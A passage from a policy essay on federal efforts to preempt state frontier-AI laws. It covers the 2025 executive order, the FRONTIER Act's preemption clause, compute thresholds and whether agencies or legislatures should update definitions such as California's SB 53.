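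- Executive Order 14365, signed by President Trump on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in BEAD, a federal broadband program.
- In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
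- In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would be "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Butler is right on the basic point, because an executive order directs federal officials and can't repeal a California statute. But the task force can sue and argue that a state law violates the Constitution, for instance by forcing companies to speak. The trade commission's proposal is a smaller threat to the frontier laws, since its example was a law like Colorado's AI Act rather than a duty to report incidents.

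Colorado's experience suggests that a lawsuit can lead a state to weaken its law even without a judgment. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged the state's act. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with a weaker law based on notices, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The legislature may have had other reasons, but a state that fears losing its whole law, or its broadband money, could likewise weaken a definition. So far the states with frontier laws have kept them, and CSIS notes that states continued to legislate despite federal policy.

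### The federal bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation says Obernolte's draft Great American AI Act used California's definition of a frontier model. Three years is a long time to keep that definition's compute threshold fixed, because the computation available for AI worldwide would grow almost 70-fold in that time at the rate Kumar and Manning assume.

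The same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Broadband Breakfast reports that section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The state frontier laws mainly cover these subjects. The bill would not affect general laws, rules for companies that deploy or use AI, protections for minors or the states' own purchasing.

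Much could depend on what "new" means in that clause. If it means obligations enacted after the federal law, SB 53 might survive as it stands, but an amendment that lowered its threshold or widened its incident categories would be barred. California's definitions would then be frozen, along with any mistakes in them. If "new" means anything beyond what federal law requires, the existing state duties could fall as well. In court, a company would have good reason to argue for the second reading, and states for the first.

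In November Trahan outlined a revised version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Hashim and colleagues say it also includes a new category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. States could keep strengthening their laws, but someone would have to decide what "more protective" means. Suppose the federal threshold is 10^25 and the federal deadline for incident reports is 30 days. California's threshold of 10^26 covers fewer models, but its 15-day deadline is stricter. If a court compares the laws clause by clause, California could keep its deadline for the models it covers, but the result is hard to predict if the court compares the laws as wholes.

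A threshold of 10^25 has been proposed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which David Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. He warned that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he thought some of its ideas reasonable if limited to true frontier companies.

A federal definition would affect California even without preemption, because the Department of Technology must align its recommendations with federal definitions where doing so is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress set the threshold at 10^25 operations, the department would need a reason not to recommend the same figure. It could object to a threshold of 10^27 because that would leave out models the act was meant to cover. Either way, a company that persuaded Congress would have a better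 argument in California.

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. That seems fair, because a bill still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Neither full preemption nor a strong federal floor would be easy to pass.

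### Easy to update or hard to lobby

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation consult the private sector to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, and update it regularly. A technical agency could correct an outdated number faster than a legislature, and could use test results that lawmakers cannot judge.

But an agency that can easily update a definition can also easily weaken it. The companies that know most about dangerous capabilities are the ones the definition would regulate, and consulting them gives them influence over it. The federal center also answers to an administration that has asked for a minimally burdensome standard. If one federal definition replaced the states' definitions, a single decision could exempt a company in every state.

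Entrenchment requires a public vote for each change, and it gives developers a stable rule when they plan a training run a year ahead. It doesn't prevent lobbying. Winshell reported that SB 53 itself became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry, and the Assembly's analysis lists the loss of the Attorney General's power and the $500 million revenue test in the same set of amendments. There was also a reasonable objection to that power, because the Attorney General would have both written the definition and sued companies under it. Lawmakers could have met this objection by giving the power to another agency instead of abolishing it.

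The choice doesn't have to be the same for every part of a definition. Numerical thresholds become outdated quickly, as Reason Foundation and LawAI both warned, whereas a word such as "deploy" should mean much the same in ten years. The EU comes closest to this split, because the Commission can change the number but not the definitions in Article 3. New York does nearly the opposite, since its office can clarify the words but changing the numbers requires a vote. In California no agency can do either by regulation, although each large developer can revise its own method for deciding when a model is substantially modified.

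California could let an agency adjust the compute threshold within a range, say from 10^25 to 10^27, if it published its evidence and took comments first. To guard against lobbying, the legislature could let the agency lower the threshold on its own but require a legislative vote to raise it. That would prevent the agency from quietly narrowing the act, but as computation became cheaper, the act would cover ordinary models and burden small developers until the legislature raised the threshold. It might be better to let the agency move the threshold in either direction and have every change lapse after two years unless the legislature confirmed it.
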